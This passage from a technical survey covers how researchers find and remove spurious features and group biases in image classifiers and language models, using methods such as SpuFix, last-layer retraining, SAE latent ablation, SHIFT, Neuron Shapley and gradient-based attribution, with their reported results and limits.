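Singla and Feizi's method found no spurious feature for "hummingbird", but Neuhaus and colleagues found one, the bird feeder, and made it their main example. Singla and Feizi's network also gives high "hummingbird" probabilities to images of feeders, so the results differ because people saw different features.

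The five neurons with the highest mean contributions to "hummingbird" largely repeated one another, and this was common. For "badger", three of the five neurons had the same five top images, so the workers effectively saw one pattern three times. Neural PCA components sometimes overlap too, but much less. In the worst class for each method, Neuhaus and colleagues counted 28 pairs of identical top images among the neurons and 10 among the components. The earlier work found no spurious feature for 46 of the 100 classes in Spurious ImageNet.

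The neuron method still found more spurious features overall, 630 against 322, because it counted any feature that most workers placed outside the object, whether or not that feature could produce the label alone. The two totals are therefore counts of different things, and neither is an estimate of how many shortcuts ImageNet networks contain.

### Removing a component's positive contribution

Neural PCA splits a logit into a class average and one part per component, so the part that belongs to a spurious component is easy to remove. SpuFix subtracts it only when it is positive:

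$$f_k^{\text{SpuFix}}(x) = f_k(x) - \sum_{l \in S_k} \max\{\alpha_l(x),\,0\}$$

Here $S_k$ is the set of components that people marked as spurious for class $k$, and $\alpha_l(x)$ is the amount that component $l$ adds to the logit. No retraining is necessary.

In the earlier invented example, the feeder component added 3.06 to the "hummingbird" logit when a feeder was present and subtracted 0.54 when there was none. SpuFix removes the 3.06 but keeps the −0.54 for photographs without a feeder, so the feeder's advantage shrinks from 3.60 points to 0.54.

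SpuFix raised the mean AUC from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered accuracy from 57.4% to 56.8% on the adversarially trained ResNet-50 in which Neuhaus and colleagues had found the components. For "flagpole", the AUC rose from 0.279 to 0.819. Some of the lost accuracy had come from predicting the class from context, since in classes such as "puck" and "balance beam" the object is often missing from the cropped test image.

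To use SpuFix on another network, Neuhaus and colleagues look for the direction in that network's weighted features that varies most closely with the original component over the class's training images. They then remove the positive part along that direction. The gains are much smaller, as the table shows, and accuracy hardly changes. Stronger networks have less to gain, and the match between networks is only approximate.

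Because SpuFix and Spurious ImageNet rely on the same components, the improvement might have been partly circular. To check, the team collected ten photographs each of feeders, Venetian-style buildings and US flags without consulting any model. Although this sample was small, SpuFix reduced the adversarially trained network's errors in all three classes. The number of photographs misclassified as "hummingbird" fell from 6 to 3, as "gondola" from 8 to 4, and as "flagpole" from 7 to 0.

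### Whether the features or the weights are at fault

SpuFix corrects the logits of a trained model. Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the decision layer instead. Their test on grey backgrounds had suggested that the errors came from wrong weights rather than poor features. They froze the feature extractor and fitted a new decision layer on a small set of held-out images in which every combination of class and spurious feature was equally common. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights let the new layer drop unneeded features.

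| Dataset | Spurious feature | Worst group, original | Worst group, new layer | Average, original | Average, new layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | Negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | Mention of a group | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

These gains also suggest that the weights caused the errors, because changing the weights could not have recovered information that the features lacked. The new layer did about as well as Group DRO, a method that trains the whole network to improve performance on the worst-performing group and needs group labels for all the training data.

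Retraining the last layer helps mainly because the held-out data is balanced. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found no improvement when the held-out data had the same imbalance as the training data. Someone who wants to repair a network this way therefore has to know the shortcut, or at least be able to find images that lack it. Moayeri and colleagues used their rankings to select the 100 images per class that showed the spurious features least. Retuning the decision layers of five models on these images reduced the accuracy gap by 10 to 20 points and lowered overall accuracy by 1 to 3 points.

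How the layer is fitted can also affect worst-group accuracy. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) compared linear classifiers trained on the same frozen features. Whitening, which rescales the features and removes the correlations between them, raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 points over untouched features and by 23.6 points over standardized ones. It made no significant difference on MultiNLI. Since the features contained the same information each time, the Waterbirds result supports the view that the weights cause the low accuracy there. Sparse decision layers may have the same problem, because they usually start from standardized features.

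In other cases the features are also part of the problem. Kirichenko and colleagues built images with an easy digit in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half. During training, the digit predicted the label perfectly. A new last layer could still recover the harder picture from the features when it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but did so poorly when it was a photograph of a car or truck. They also tried to make an ImageNet network rely on shape instead of texture. Retraining its last layer on images without normal textures raised the share of decisions based on shape from 21.4% to 34.0%, but a whole network trained on such images reached 81.4%.

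Retraining a network's last layer can't always remove a shortcut. In a collection of skin photographs, nearly half of the harmless lesions had a coloured patch stuck to the skin nearby, and none of the cancers did. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, retrained the last layer on balanced data. Accuracy on cancers without a patch rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, but accuracy on harmless lesions without a patch fell from 94.3% to 77.7%. The new layer gave a weight of zero to 96% of the neurons. In heatmaps, some of the remaining neurons responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. A single weight applies to both responses, so the layer can't keep one without the other. Le and colleagues show only a few such neurons and caution that the heatmaps may be inaccurate.

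Earlier layers may still contain useful information that the last layer has lost or mixed up. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) selects the most useful features from every layer of a ResNet-50, then fits a classifier on balanced data. Compared with retraining the last layer alone, this raised worst-group accuracy from 86.0% to 88.6% on CelebA and from 67.3% to 69.7% on a set of skin lesions, though the second gain is no larger than the variation between runs. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst group fell from 92.8% to 90.9%. Most of the selected features came from the late layers. The last layer's weights therefore explain most of the problem on Waterbirds, but Waterbirds is an easy case because pretraining on ImageNet already teaches a network to recognise birds.

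### Removing the shortcut before the decision layer

A sparse autoencoder is an obvious tool for the neurons that respond to both lesions and patches. In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026) trained one on the activations that enter the decision layer. They used a few labelled images to calculate how strongly each latent correlated with the shortcut, set the most correlated 1% of latents to zero, and rebuilt the activations. The unchanged decision layer then classified the images using the rebuilt activations.

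The table gives worst-group accuracy with 25 labelled images from each of the four groups.

| Network and dataset | Original | Last layer retrained | Latents set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 67.9% | 78.4% | 83.3% |
| ResNet-50, skin lesions | 33.5% | 20.6% | 74.9% |
| AlexNet, Waterbirds | 20.2% | 58.4% | 41.2% |
| AlexNet, skin lesions | 38.6% | 47.0% | 52.8% |

The method is most useful when labels are scarce, because choosing a few latents takes less data than fitting thousands of weights. With 200 images per group, retraining did almost as well as the method on ResNet-50, and better than it on skin lesions with AlexNet. On Waterbirds with AlexNet, retraining did better regardless of the number of labels. AlexNet is an older and simpler network, and its features may not distinguish birds from backgrounds well enough for an SAE to separate them.

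It is less certain that the chosen latents represent only the shortcut. On Waterbirds, accuracy stayed about the same until Ahsan and colleagues zeroed over 70% of ResNet-50's latents. They see this as a sign that shortcut and core features are well separated, but it could also mean that most latents have little effect on the answer. The paper doesn't compare the result with zeroing random latents, or with rebuilding the activations without zeroing any.

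Other researchers have removed background information from CLIP, which can sort waterbirds from landbirds without any training on the task by comparing each image with a text description of the two classes. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) split CLIP's image representations into learned concepts and rebuilt them without the background concepts, which improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 22.6%. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, did something similar using the weights alone, with no images. They studied CLIP's attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between regions of an image. Each head multiplies what it reads, $x$, by a weight matrix $W$, and singular value decomposition splits this into separate steps:

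$$xW = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(x \cdot u_i)\,v_i^{\top}$$

The head measures how much of the pattern $u_i$ is present, scales the result by $\sigma_i$, and writes it out in the direction $v_i$. Because CLIP puts images and text in the same space, Gentile and colleagues could describe each $v_i$ as a mixture of a few words or phrases. One direction, for example, matched "ocean beach" and "surf culture". They used a language model to pick out the directions related to backgrounds, then removed them by setting their $\sigma_i$ to zero.

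Removing the selected directions raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 47.9% to 70.6%, and overall accuracy from 73.5% to 82.7%. Removing the same number of directions at random lowered worst-group accuracy to 45.1%, so the choice of directions mattered. Deleting whole attention heads gave a worst-group accuracy of 68.0%, nearly as good as removing the selected directions. Retraining the last layer gave a much higher 92.9%, although that figure comes from a different network that had been trained on Waterbirds.

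### What the judges can miss

All of these methods need someone to decide which features are spurious, and people disagree. For the class "groom", four of the five neurons that Singla and Feizi's method selected responded to much the same photographs. Workers marked three of those four neurons spurious and the other core, in some cases by three votes to two. Whether a feature is spurious also depends on the class. Moayeri and colleagues found that 63.8% of their spurious features were core features of some other class. Flowers, for example, are a core feature of "daisy" but a spurious one for "monarch butterfly".

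*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 to list objects that often appear with a target object, then used an object detector to find photographs with and without each one. It tested models that answer questions about images and kept the cue that made the most difference for each target. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy at recognising objects in everyday photographs was 88.0% when the target's strongest cue was present and 67.6% when it was absent. Choosing the largest of many gaps exaggerates the typical effect, but the gaps also exceeded those of a random baseline. Because the method does not examine the model's internals, it can find a shortcut but not the feature responsible.

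It can also find only cues that the detector can draw a box around, so Hosseini and colleagues had GPT-4 discard cues such as sunlight. Heatmaps have a similar limit, and Singla and Feizi warn that their method may miss signals with no specific location, such as gender or race. A heatmap over a face looks the same whether the feature responds to a smile or to the person's sex. Moayeri and colleagues made such cues easier to notice by also showing the images that activated a feature least, so that a judge could see what differed. Ahsan and colleagues' correlations need no heatmap, but someone must first suspect the shortcut and label images for it.

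## Finding reliance on gender, religion and other group features

A feature for gender, race or religion is easier to recognise in text than in photographs, because it usually responds to particular words. In 2021, Wong and colleagues used this to compare two toxicity classifiers, Toxic-BERT and Debiased-BERT. Other research had shown that Toxic-BERT treated mentions of certain groups as evidence of toxicity, and Debiased-BERT was an attempt to correct this.

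Identity words, such as the names of religions, made up 27% of the word clouds for Toxic-BERT's toxicity features. The correction in Debiased-BERT reversed this bias instead of removing it. Identity words no longer counted as evidence of toxicity, but they made up 43% of the word clouds for non-toxicity features.

Adding the single word "christianity" changed Debiased-BERT's answer for most of the toxic comments (74.4% with the sparse layer and 62.2% with the original). Under the counterfactual fairness measure used here, the answer should stay the same when only the mention of a group changes. In the paper's three printed examples, the toxicity score fell from 0.51 or 0.52 to between 0.45 and 0.49, and the threshold was 0.5, so a small effect was enough to change these answers. Adding a neutral word to the same comments would show how much of the effect came from the mention of religion.

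The bias was harder to see in the top features of the dense layers. Measuring it in Toxic-BERT had previously required comments labeled with the groups they mention. The word clouds don't need these labels, so they are an easy way to spot possible biases, which a test like the one with "christianity" can then check.

### Removing gender from a profession classifier

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tried to remove a profession classifier's reliance on gender without training examples that broke the link between the two. They used Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies labeled by profession and gender. Their training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. Retraining the last layer on balanced data would have required male nurses and female professors, which the training set lacked.

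Their method, SHIFT, starts with a trained classifier, here a linear layer on top of the small language model Pythia-70M. The team estimated how much zeroing each SAE latent would change the classifier's output and selected the 67 latents with the largest effects. A person looked at the texts that most activated each latent and the words whose probability it changed, then judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession, including some that promoted female-associated language in biographies of women. The team set these 55 to zero and, as an optional last step, retrained the classifier on the same training set.

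The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The team scored each classifier's answers against the profession labels and against the gender labels, where "nurse" counted as correct for every woman and "professor" for every man. A classifier that ignores gender should score about 50% on the gender labels.

| Method | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
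|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Ablating 55 neurons chosen using the balanced set | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Ablating 55 latents chosen using the balanced set | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

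Concept bottleneck probing fits a classifier to scores for how closely a text matches a list of named concepts.

Because the four groups are the same size, the profession accuracy $P$ and the gender accuracy $G$ determine how the classifier did on biographies that fit the training pattern and on those that break it:

$$A_{\text{fit}} = P + G - 0.5, \qquad A_{\text{break}} = P - G + 0.5$$

The original classifier correctly classified about 99% of the male professors and female nurses, but only about 25% of the female professors and male nurses. SHIFT changed these figures to 92.5% and 84.5%. The gap between the two accuracies is $2G - 1$. It also equals the statistical parity difference, a fairness measure that here is the share of women labelled "nurse" minus the same share for men. SHIFT reduced this gap from 75 percentage points to 8, and to 4 with retraining.

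Choosing latents by human judgement gave the same profession accuracy as choosing them with the help of gender labels. (The worst-group figure for choosing with labels, 62.9%, doesn't fit that method's other two figures, which imply at least 68%.) Neurons did much worse, even with the labels. The team tried to judge neurons by hand but gave up because almost none of them had a recognisable meaning.

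SHIFT can remove only what the SAEs have captured. The SAEs did not reproduce 1–15% of the variance in Pythia's activations, and this remainder could still contain information about gender that nobody can inspect. The experiment also covered only one very small model and two professions.

### Automating the human judgement

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, turned SHIFT into an automatic test of SAEs. They fit a linear probe for profession to the biased data and give each latent $i$ the score

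$$I_i = (w \cdot d_i)\,(\bar{z}_i^{+} - \bar{z}_i^{-})$$

Here $w$ is the probe's weight vector and $d_i$ is the latent's decoder column, so $w \cdot d_i$ is the latent's effective weight. The terms $\bar{z}_i^{+}$ and $\bar{z}_i^{-}$ are the latent's average activations on texts from the two classes. A latent that is equally active in both classes scores zero, however large its weight.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, then replaces the human judge. It receives the five texts that activate a latent most and the five words that the latent promotes most, and rates from 0 to 4 how closely the latent relates to each concept. The test zeroes high-scoring latents that Claude rates as unrelated to profession. Claude's ratings agreed only moderately with human ones, at 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

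A faster version replaces the judge with a second probe, fitted to predict gender, and zeroes the latents that contribute most to that probe's predictions. This changes the task, because SHIFT was meant to work even when nobody knew in advance that gender was the problem.

The final score compares the probe's profession accuracy on balanced data before ablation ($A_{\text{base}}$), after it ($A_{\text{abl}}$), and for a probe trained without the bias ($A_{\text{oracle}}$):

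$$S = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

A score of 1 means that ablation recovered all the accuracy lost to the bias, and a negative score means that ablation lowered accuracy. By this formula, SHIFT's result on Pythia-70M without retraining would score $(88.5 - 61.9)/(93.0 - 61.9)$, or 0.86.

SAEBench, a collection of tests for SAEs, includes this test under the name spurious correlation removal. The score measures how well an SAE separates two concepts into different latents, so researchers use it to compare SAEs. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) used it to evaluate a new way of training SAEs. On Pythia-160M, SAEs trained this way scored higher than standard ones at every level of sparsity. On the larger Gemma 2 2B, standard SAEs scored slightly higher when about 110 or fewer latents were active at a time, and lower when more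 were active.

A high score doesn't show that a classifier is fair, because the formula uses only average accuracy. A classifier that was right about everyone in three of the groups and 54% of the fourth would also average 88.5%, and would score the same 0.86 as SHIFT.

### Ranking latents by fitted weights

SHIFT estimates the effect of every latent, which requires running the language model forwards and backwards many times. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proposes CircuitLasso, which needs less compute. It averages the latents from one layer over each biography, fits a sparse linear classifier that predicts profession from them, and ranks the latents by the absolute value of their weights. A person marks the latents related to gender, and the classifier predicts profession again with those set to zero. As with SHIFT, retraining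 is optional.

| Model | SHIFT | CircuitLasso | SHIFT with retraining | CircuitLasso with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 258 s | 37 s | 356 s | 62 s |
| Gemma-2-2B | 371 s | 47 s | 477 s | 73 s |
| Gemma-2-9B | 908 s | 107 s | 1,056 s | 125 s |

CircuitLasso was seven to eight times faster without retraining. However, these times don't include the human work, and judging several dozen latents by hand probably takes longer than either computation. The speedup would matter more if a language model judged the latents.

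The next table gives profession accuracy on the balanced test set, followed by accuracy on the worst group.

| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% / 24.4% | 69.6% / 4.1% | 70.8% / 23.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% / 67.7% | 90.1% / 86.8% | 94.7% / 91.5% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% / 76.0% | 72.8% / 43.7% | 77.1% / 67.9% |
| CircuitLasso | 90.5% / 75.8% | 77.5% / 50.5% | 81.5% / 69.8% |
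| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% / 89.0% | 94.2% / 92.4% | 96.0% / 90.3% |
| CircuitLasso with retraining | 94.2% / 88.7% | 95.1% / 92.9% | 96.9% / 91.5% |

With retraining, the two methods differ by about one percentage point in profession accuracy. Ablation accounted for most of SHIFT's improvement on Pythia-70M, but on the larger Gemma-2-2B it raised profession accuracy by only 3.2 points, and retraining added another 21.4.

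The gender accuracy of SHIFT on Gemma-2-2B helps explain this. Ablation lowered it from 79.5% to 51.6%. If the figure has the same meaning as in the study by Marks and colleagues, accuracy fell from 99% to 74% on male professors and female nurses, and rose from 40% to 71% on female professors and male nurses. Much of the gap would then have closed because the classifier got worse at the biographies it had been classifying correctly. Accuracy on one of the four groups was still only 43.7% after ablation. This would happen if the edited classifier labeled many nurses of both sexes "professor", an error that retraining can correct.

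CircuitLasso is less useful for auditing a classifier already in use, because its weights belong to a new classifier fitted to the latents. Like any sparse refit, it may also drop a latent that the existing classifier uses.

### Neurons and weights behind unequal errors

Investigators use SHIFT and CircuitLasso to look for features that represent a group. They can also start from errors that are unequal across groups and look for the parts of the network that contribute to them, whatever those parts represent.

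Ghorbani and Zou (2020) did this in *Neuron Shapley* with SqueezeNet, a small image network that they trained on CelebA's celebrity faces to classify people as women or men. It was 98.0% accurate on CelebA. On PPB, a set of faces that represents Black women, Black men, white women and white men equally, its accuracy averaged 84.9% and was only 54.7% for Black women. Gender is the label in this task, so a feature for gender is a core feature, and removing it would take away information the network needs to classify correctly.

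They gave each of the network's 2,976 filters, units that look for one pattern across the whole image, a Shapley value. This is a concept from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. If $N$ is the set of all $n$ filters and $V(S)$ is the network's accuracy when only the filters in $S$ are working, then filter $i$ gets

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

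A filter's value is the average change in accuracy from adding it, over all the combinations of other filters it could join. Suppose a network with two filters has an accuracy of 50% with neither, 70% with A alone, 40% with B alone and 65% with both. Adding A raises accuracy by 20 points on its own and by 25 when B is present, so its value is 22.5. Adding B lowers accuracy by 10 points on its own and by 5 when A is present, so its value is −7.5. The two values add up to 15, the number of points gained by adding both filters. Ablating one filter at a time could miss interactions between filters.

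Thousands of filters form too many combinations to try them all, so Ghorbani and Zou removed filters in random orders. They stopped each run once the network was too damaged to be informative, and used most of the computation on filters close to the cutoff for the top 100.

Mean-ablating the filters with the most negative Neuron Shapley values, using accuracy on PPB as $V$, raised accuracy on Black women from 54.7% to 81.9% and average PPB accuracy from 84.9% to 91.7%, with a small loss on CelebA. Removing 105 filters chosen by neuron conductance, a gradient-based score, raised the average to only 88.7%, even though this was many more filters than Neuron Shapley needed. The fairness measure in this comparison is average accuracy on a balanced set of faces, which can rise even if the gap between groups doesn't shrink. The filters were also chosen using PPB accuracy, so a test on other faces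 would be stronger evidence.

Openja, Arcaini and colleagues (2025), in *FairFLRep*, look for individual weights in the last layer instead. They compute two quantities for each weight. Its forward impact is similar to a contribution: the weight times the average activation of its feature, as a share of the total, multiplied by the effect of that total on the final output. Its gradient loss measures how much the network's error would change if the weight changed slightly. They compute both separately for the group that the network treats worse, $s_0$, and the group it treats better, $s_1$. When the network predicts gender and gender is also the group, they combine the results as follows:

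$$\text{score}(w) = W_{\text{neg}}\,\frac{g(w \mid \text{wrong}, s_0)}{1 + g(w \mid \text{wrong}, s_1)} - W_{\text{pos}}\,\frac{g(w \mid \text{right}, s_0)}{1 + g(w \mid \text{right}, s_1)}$$

Here $g$ is either the forward impact or the gradient loss, computed on wrong or right predictions. $W_{\text{neg}}$ is the error rate of the disadvantaged group divided by that of the other. If a network misclassifies three of five women and one of five men, $W_{\text{neg}}$ is 3. $W_{\text{pos}}$ compares the rates of correct answers the other way round, and is 2 in this example. FairFLRep selects weights that no other weight beats on both scores, then searches for new values that improve a chosen fairness measure. The user can choose from four:

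- the statistical parity difference, which compares how often each group gets the favourable answer;
- disparate impact, which is the ratio of those two rates;
- the difference in true positive rates, meaning how often people who deserve the favourable answer get it;
- the difference in false positive rates, meaning how often people who don't deserve it get it anyway.

The experiments covered four sets of face images (FairFace, UTKFace, LFW and CelebA) and four sets of tabular records, including the COMPAS data on reoffending and the Adult data on income. For gender prediction from faces, FairFLRep was fairer than Arachne, a general repair method, in 29 of 32 comparisons. It was less accurate in 19 of them, which is unsurprising because its search doesn't factor in accuracy.

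These results are weak evidence that the selected weights cause the bias. Openja and colleagues also tested a version that finds weights with Arachne's method, which has no fairness terms in its scores, and then repairs them with FairFLRep's search. FairFLRep was fairer than this version in only 7 of 32 comparisons and tied in 23, so most of the benefit seems to come from the search for new values rather than the choice of weights. The fairness definitions are also a problem when gender is both the label and the group, because a perfect gender classifier would then have the largest possible statistical parity difference. The team presumably compared rates of correct answers in that case.

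### Race and gender in hiring models

Researchers have applied similar edits to language models that screen job applicants. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) tested commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, and open ones, including Gemma-2 27B and Mistral-24B. Adding realistic details to the prompt made interview rates differ by up to 12% between races or genders. These details included a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

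The study then found directions in the models' activations that correlated with race and gender, and neutralised them with affine concept editing. In its usual form, this replaces the part of the activations $h$ that lies along a direction $u$ of length 1 with a constant $c$:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot u)\,u + c\,u$$

Every applicant then has the same value along that direction, much as mean-ablation gives a single feature the same value for every input. The edit typically reduced the gap in interview rates to less than 1%, and always to less than 2.5%, while mostly preserving the model's performance. The directions came from a simple synthetic dataset but carried over to more realistic applications. The edit changes activations, so outsiders can make it only in open models.

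An edit made for one model may be wrong for its successor. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared callback rates for paired applications across 14 language models, using over 24,000 job postings per model. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White applicants by 2.12 percentage points. OpenAI's 2024 model favoured Black applicants by 0.61 points, and the gap had disappeared by 2026. Adding a fixed correction for the 2023 bias to the 2024 model would have increased its bias in favour of Black applicants, much as the correction to Debiased-BERT created a bias in the opposite direction.

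### Proxies and features that correct for a difference

A feature that encodes a group may serve a neutral purpose, such as helping a language model choose the right pronoun when it summarises a résumé. Even a large weight on such a feature in a hiring decision can have different explanations, as two invented hiring models show. The table gives each feature's average contribution to women's scores minus its average contribution to men's, for equally qualified applicants.

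| | Years of unbroken employment | Gender | Hobbies | Total gap | Gap after zeroing the gender feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.0 | −0.8 | −0.4 | −1.2 | −0.4 |
| Model B | −0.6 | +0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.6 |

Model A penalises women directly and also penalises hobbies that are more common among women. Zeroing the gender feature removes two thirds of the gap, but the hobbies still act as a proxy for gender. In model B, women have fewer years of unbroken employment because more of them have taken parental leave, and the gender feature makes up for this. Zeroing it creates a gap. Openja and colleagues write that a high weight for gender in a hiring model indicates bias, but in model B that inference would lead to a harmful repair. The weights can't show whether it is legally or morally acceptable for an employer to use gender, even to correct for such a difference.

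Real models have many possible proxies for group features. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models on 4,000 variants of 100 résumés for jobs in Singapore, covering four ethnicities and two genders. The résumés were anonymised, but an applicant's languages were enough to infer ethnicity, and hobbies and activities gave clues to gender. The study measured fairness by how often each group won a direct comparison and how often it received the top score. Asking a model to explain its choice sometimes increased the bias.

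Removing proxies can help when they are easy to identify. *Addressing Bias in LLMs* (2025) trained a résumé-scoring tool on gender-biased scores and extracted the 20 words that most influenced each prediction. Some were explicitly gendered, and others, including words from education, matched gender stereotypes. Removing gendered words from the biographies evened out the shares of women and men among the 500 highest-scoring candidates, and the tool also found more of the suitable candidates. But a word such as "nursing" can be both a proxy for gender and a real qualification, so removing it can discard evidence the employer needs.

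Ablation can also make the remaining bias harder to find. After someone zeroes the gender feature in model A, an auditor searching for gender features will find none, even though women still score 0.4 points lower. Retraining on the same biased hiring decisions could increase the weight on hobbies and restore part of the original gap. An auditor therefore needs gender labels for a test set, even if the model never receives them. With these labels, the auditor can compare outcomes for equally qualified women and men, and fit a new probe to see whether the activations still predict gender. If the activations predict gender but outcomes are equal, the model may be using the information for something harmless.

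Whether a feature looks like a fault can also depend on the fairness measure. Suppose 90% of the nurses and 50% of the professors in a set of biographies are women. A perfect profession classifier would label a larger share of the women than of the men "nurse", so its statistical parity difference would be far from zero. An investigator using this measure might ablate accurate features to make the two shares equal. The classifier's true positive rates would be 100% for both women and men, so comparing those rates instead would reveal no gap to repair.

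## Tracing errors in models that generate text

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each choice of token is a classification. The last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a logit, and the model picks one of the likelier tokens and adds it to the input for the next step. To trace an error in a 300-token answer, an investigator has to work out which of the 300 choices went wrong. The features that people can name also tend to come from the middle layers. Their activations pass through many nonlinear steps before they reach a logit, so they have no fixed weight for any answer.

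### Replacing the weight with a gradient

The usual substitute for a weight is a gradient, which measures how fast the output would change if the feature changed slightly on a given input. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, OpenAI, 2025) uses gradients to estimate the effect of ablating a latent.

They start from the log-loss $L$ of a completion, the text that a model writes after a prompt. The log-loss is minus the logarithm of the completion's probability, so a likely completion has a low loss. Let $a_t$ be the activations in a middle layer at token $t$ of the prompt, and let $d_i$ be the direction of SAE latent $i$, scaled to length 1. The number $a_t \cdot d_i$ measures how far the activations extend in that direction. Mean-ablation replaces it with its average over many prompts, $\bar{a} \cdot d_i$, and changes the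 loss by

$$\Delta L_{i,t} = L\big(a_t - [(a_t - \bar{a})\cdot d_i]\,d_i\big) - L(a_t)$$

If this is positive, the completion becomes less likely without the latent, so the latent was favouring it.

Measuring the change exactly takes a separate run of the model for every latent, and OpenAI's SAEs typically have two million. The gradient $g_t$ of the loss with respect to $a_t$ provides a shortcut. A small step of size $s$ along $d_i$ changes the loss by about $s\,(g_t \cdot d_i)$. Mean-ablation is a step of size $-(a_t - \bar{a})\cdot d_i$, which gives the attribution:

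$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar{a})\cdot d_i\big) \approx \Delta L_{i,t}$$

One pass forwards and one backwards through the model produce $g_t$ for every token, and each latent then needs only two dot products.

Suppose the loss falls by 0.5 for each unit along a latent's direction, and the activations are 3.0 in that direction, compared with an average of 1.0. The attribution is $0.5 \times (3.0 - 1.0) = 1.0$. Ablating the latent should raise the loss by about 1, which would make the completion about 2.7 times less likely.

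For a feature that enters the decision layer, the gradient of a logit is the feature's weight, so the same calculation is exact. In earlier layers the gradient depends on the input, so the same feature can raise an answer's logit after one prompt and lower it after another.

A large gradient only identifies latents that could change the completion. Multiplying by the difference from the average restricts the list to latents that were unusually active in this prompt. The formula also simplifies the SAE by using only the latent's direction and ignoring the encoder, so a latent can receive some attribution even when the encoder would have set it to zero.

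### When the linear estimate fails

The estimate assumes that the slope stays constant between the actual activation and the average. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives a counterexample in which the output is $1 - e^{-5x}$. Lowering $x$ from 1 to 0 lowers the output by 0.993, but the slope at $x = 1$ is only 0.034, so the linear estimate misses about 97% of the effect. Integrated gradients, a slower method, avoids most of this error by averaging the slope at several points between the two values.

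Language models contain many such flat regions. Attention, the step that moves information between tokens, uses a softmax that levels off when a token receives nearly all of the attention or almost none. *AtP* (2024) found that the linear estimate badly understated the importance of many components in these flat regions. Computing the change in attention exactly, and using the gradient only for the rest of the network, corrected many of these underestimates.

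The estimate can also be too high. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated and measured effects for the connections between a model's components. The estimates were typically about twice the measured effects, and the two were weakly related, with an $R^2$ of 0.27.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, looked for the source of these errors in models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. If an intervention changes the activations by $\Delta a$, its effect on an output $f$ is

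$$f(a + \Delta a) - f(a) = \nabla f \cdot \Delta a + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta a^{\top} H\,\Delta a + \text{remainder}$$

The first term is the attribution. The second contains $H$, the matrix of second derivatives, and measures how the slope changes along the way. Zhang and Wang found that this term accounts for most of the error and comes mainly from the layers after the component. The curvature of the neuron itself was almost uncorrelated with it (0.04). Adding the second term takes one more backward pass, and splitting the change into several steps makes the correction more accurate.

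The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest measured effects, as a percentage of the range of measured effects.

| Task and model | Attribution | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing numbers, Gemma-2-2B | 7.4% | 0.6% | not tested |
| Choosing a name, GPT-2 | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Choosing a name, Pythia-410M | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
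| Recalling a fact, Llama-3.1-8B | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Recalling a fact, Pythia-410M | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |

The correction worked well on some tasks but barely helped with factual recall, so attribution alone is weak evidence of why a model got a fact wrong.

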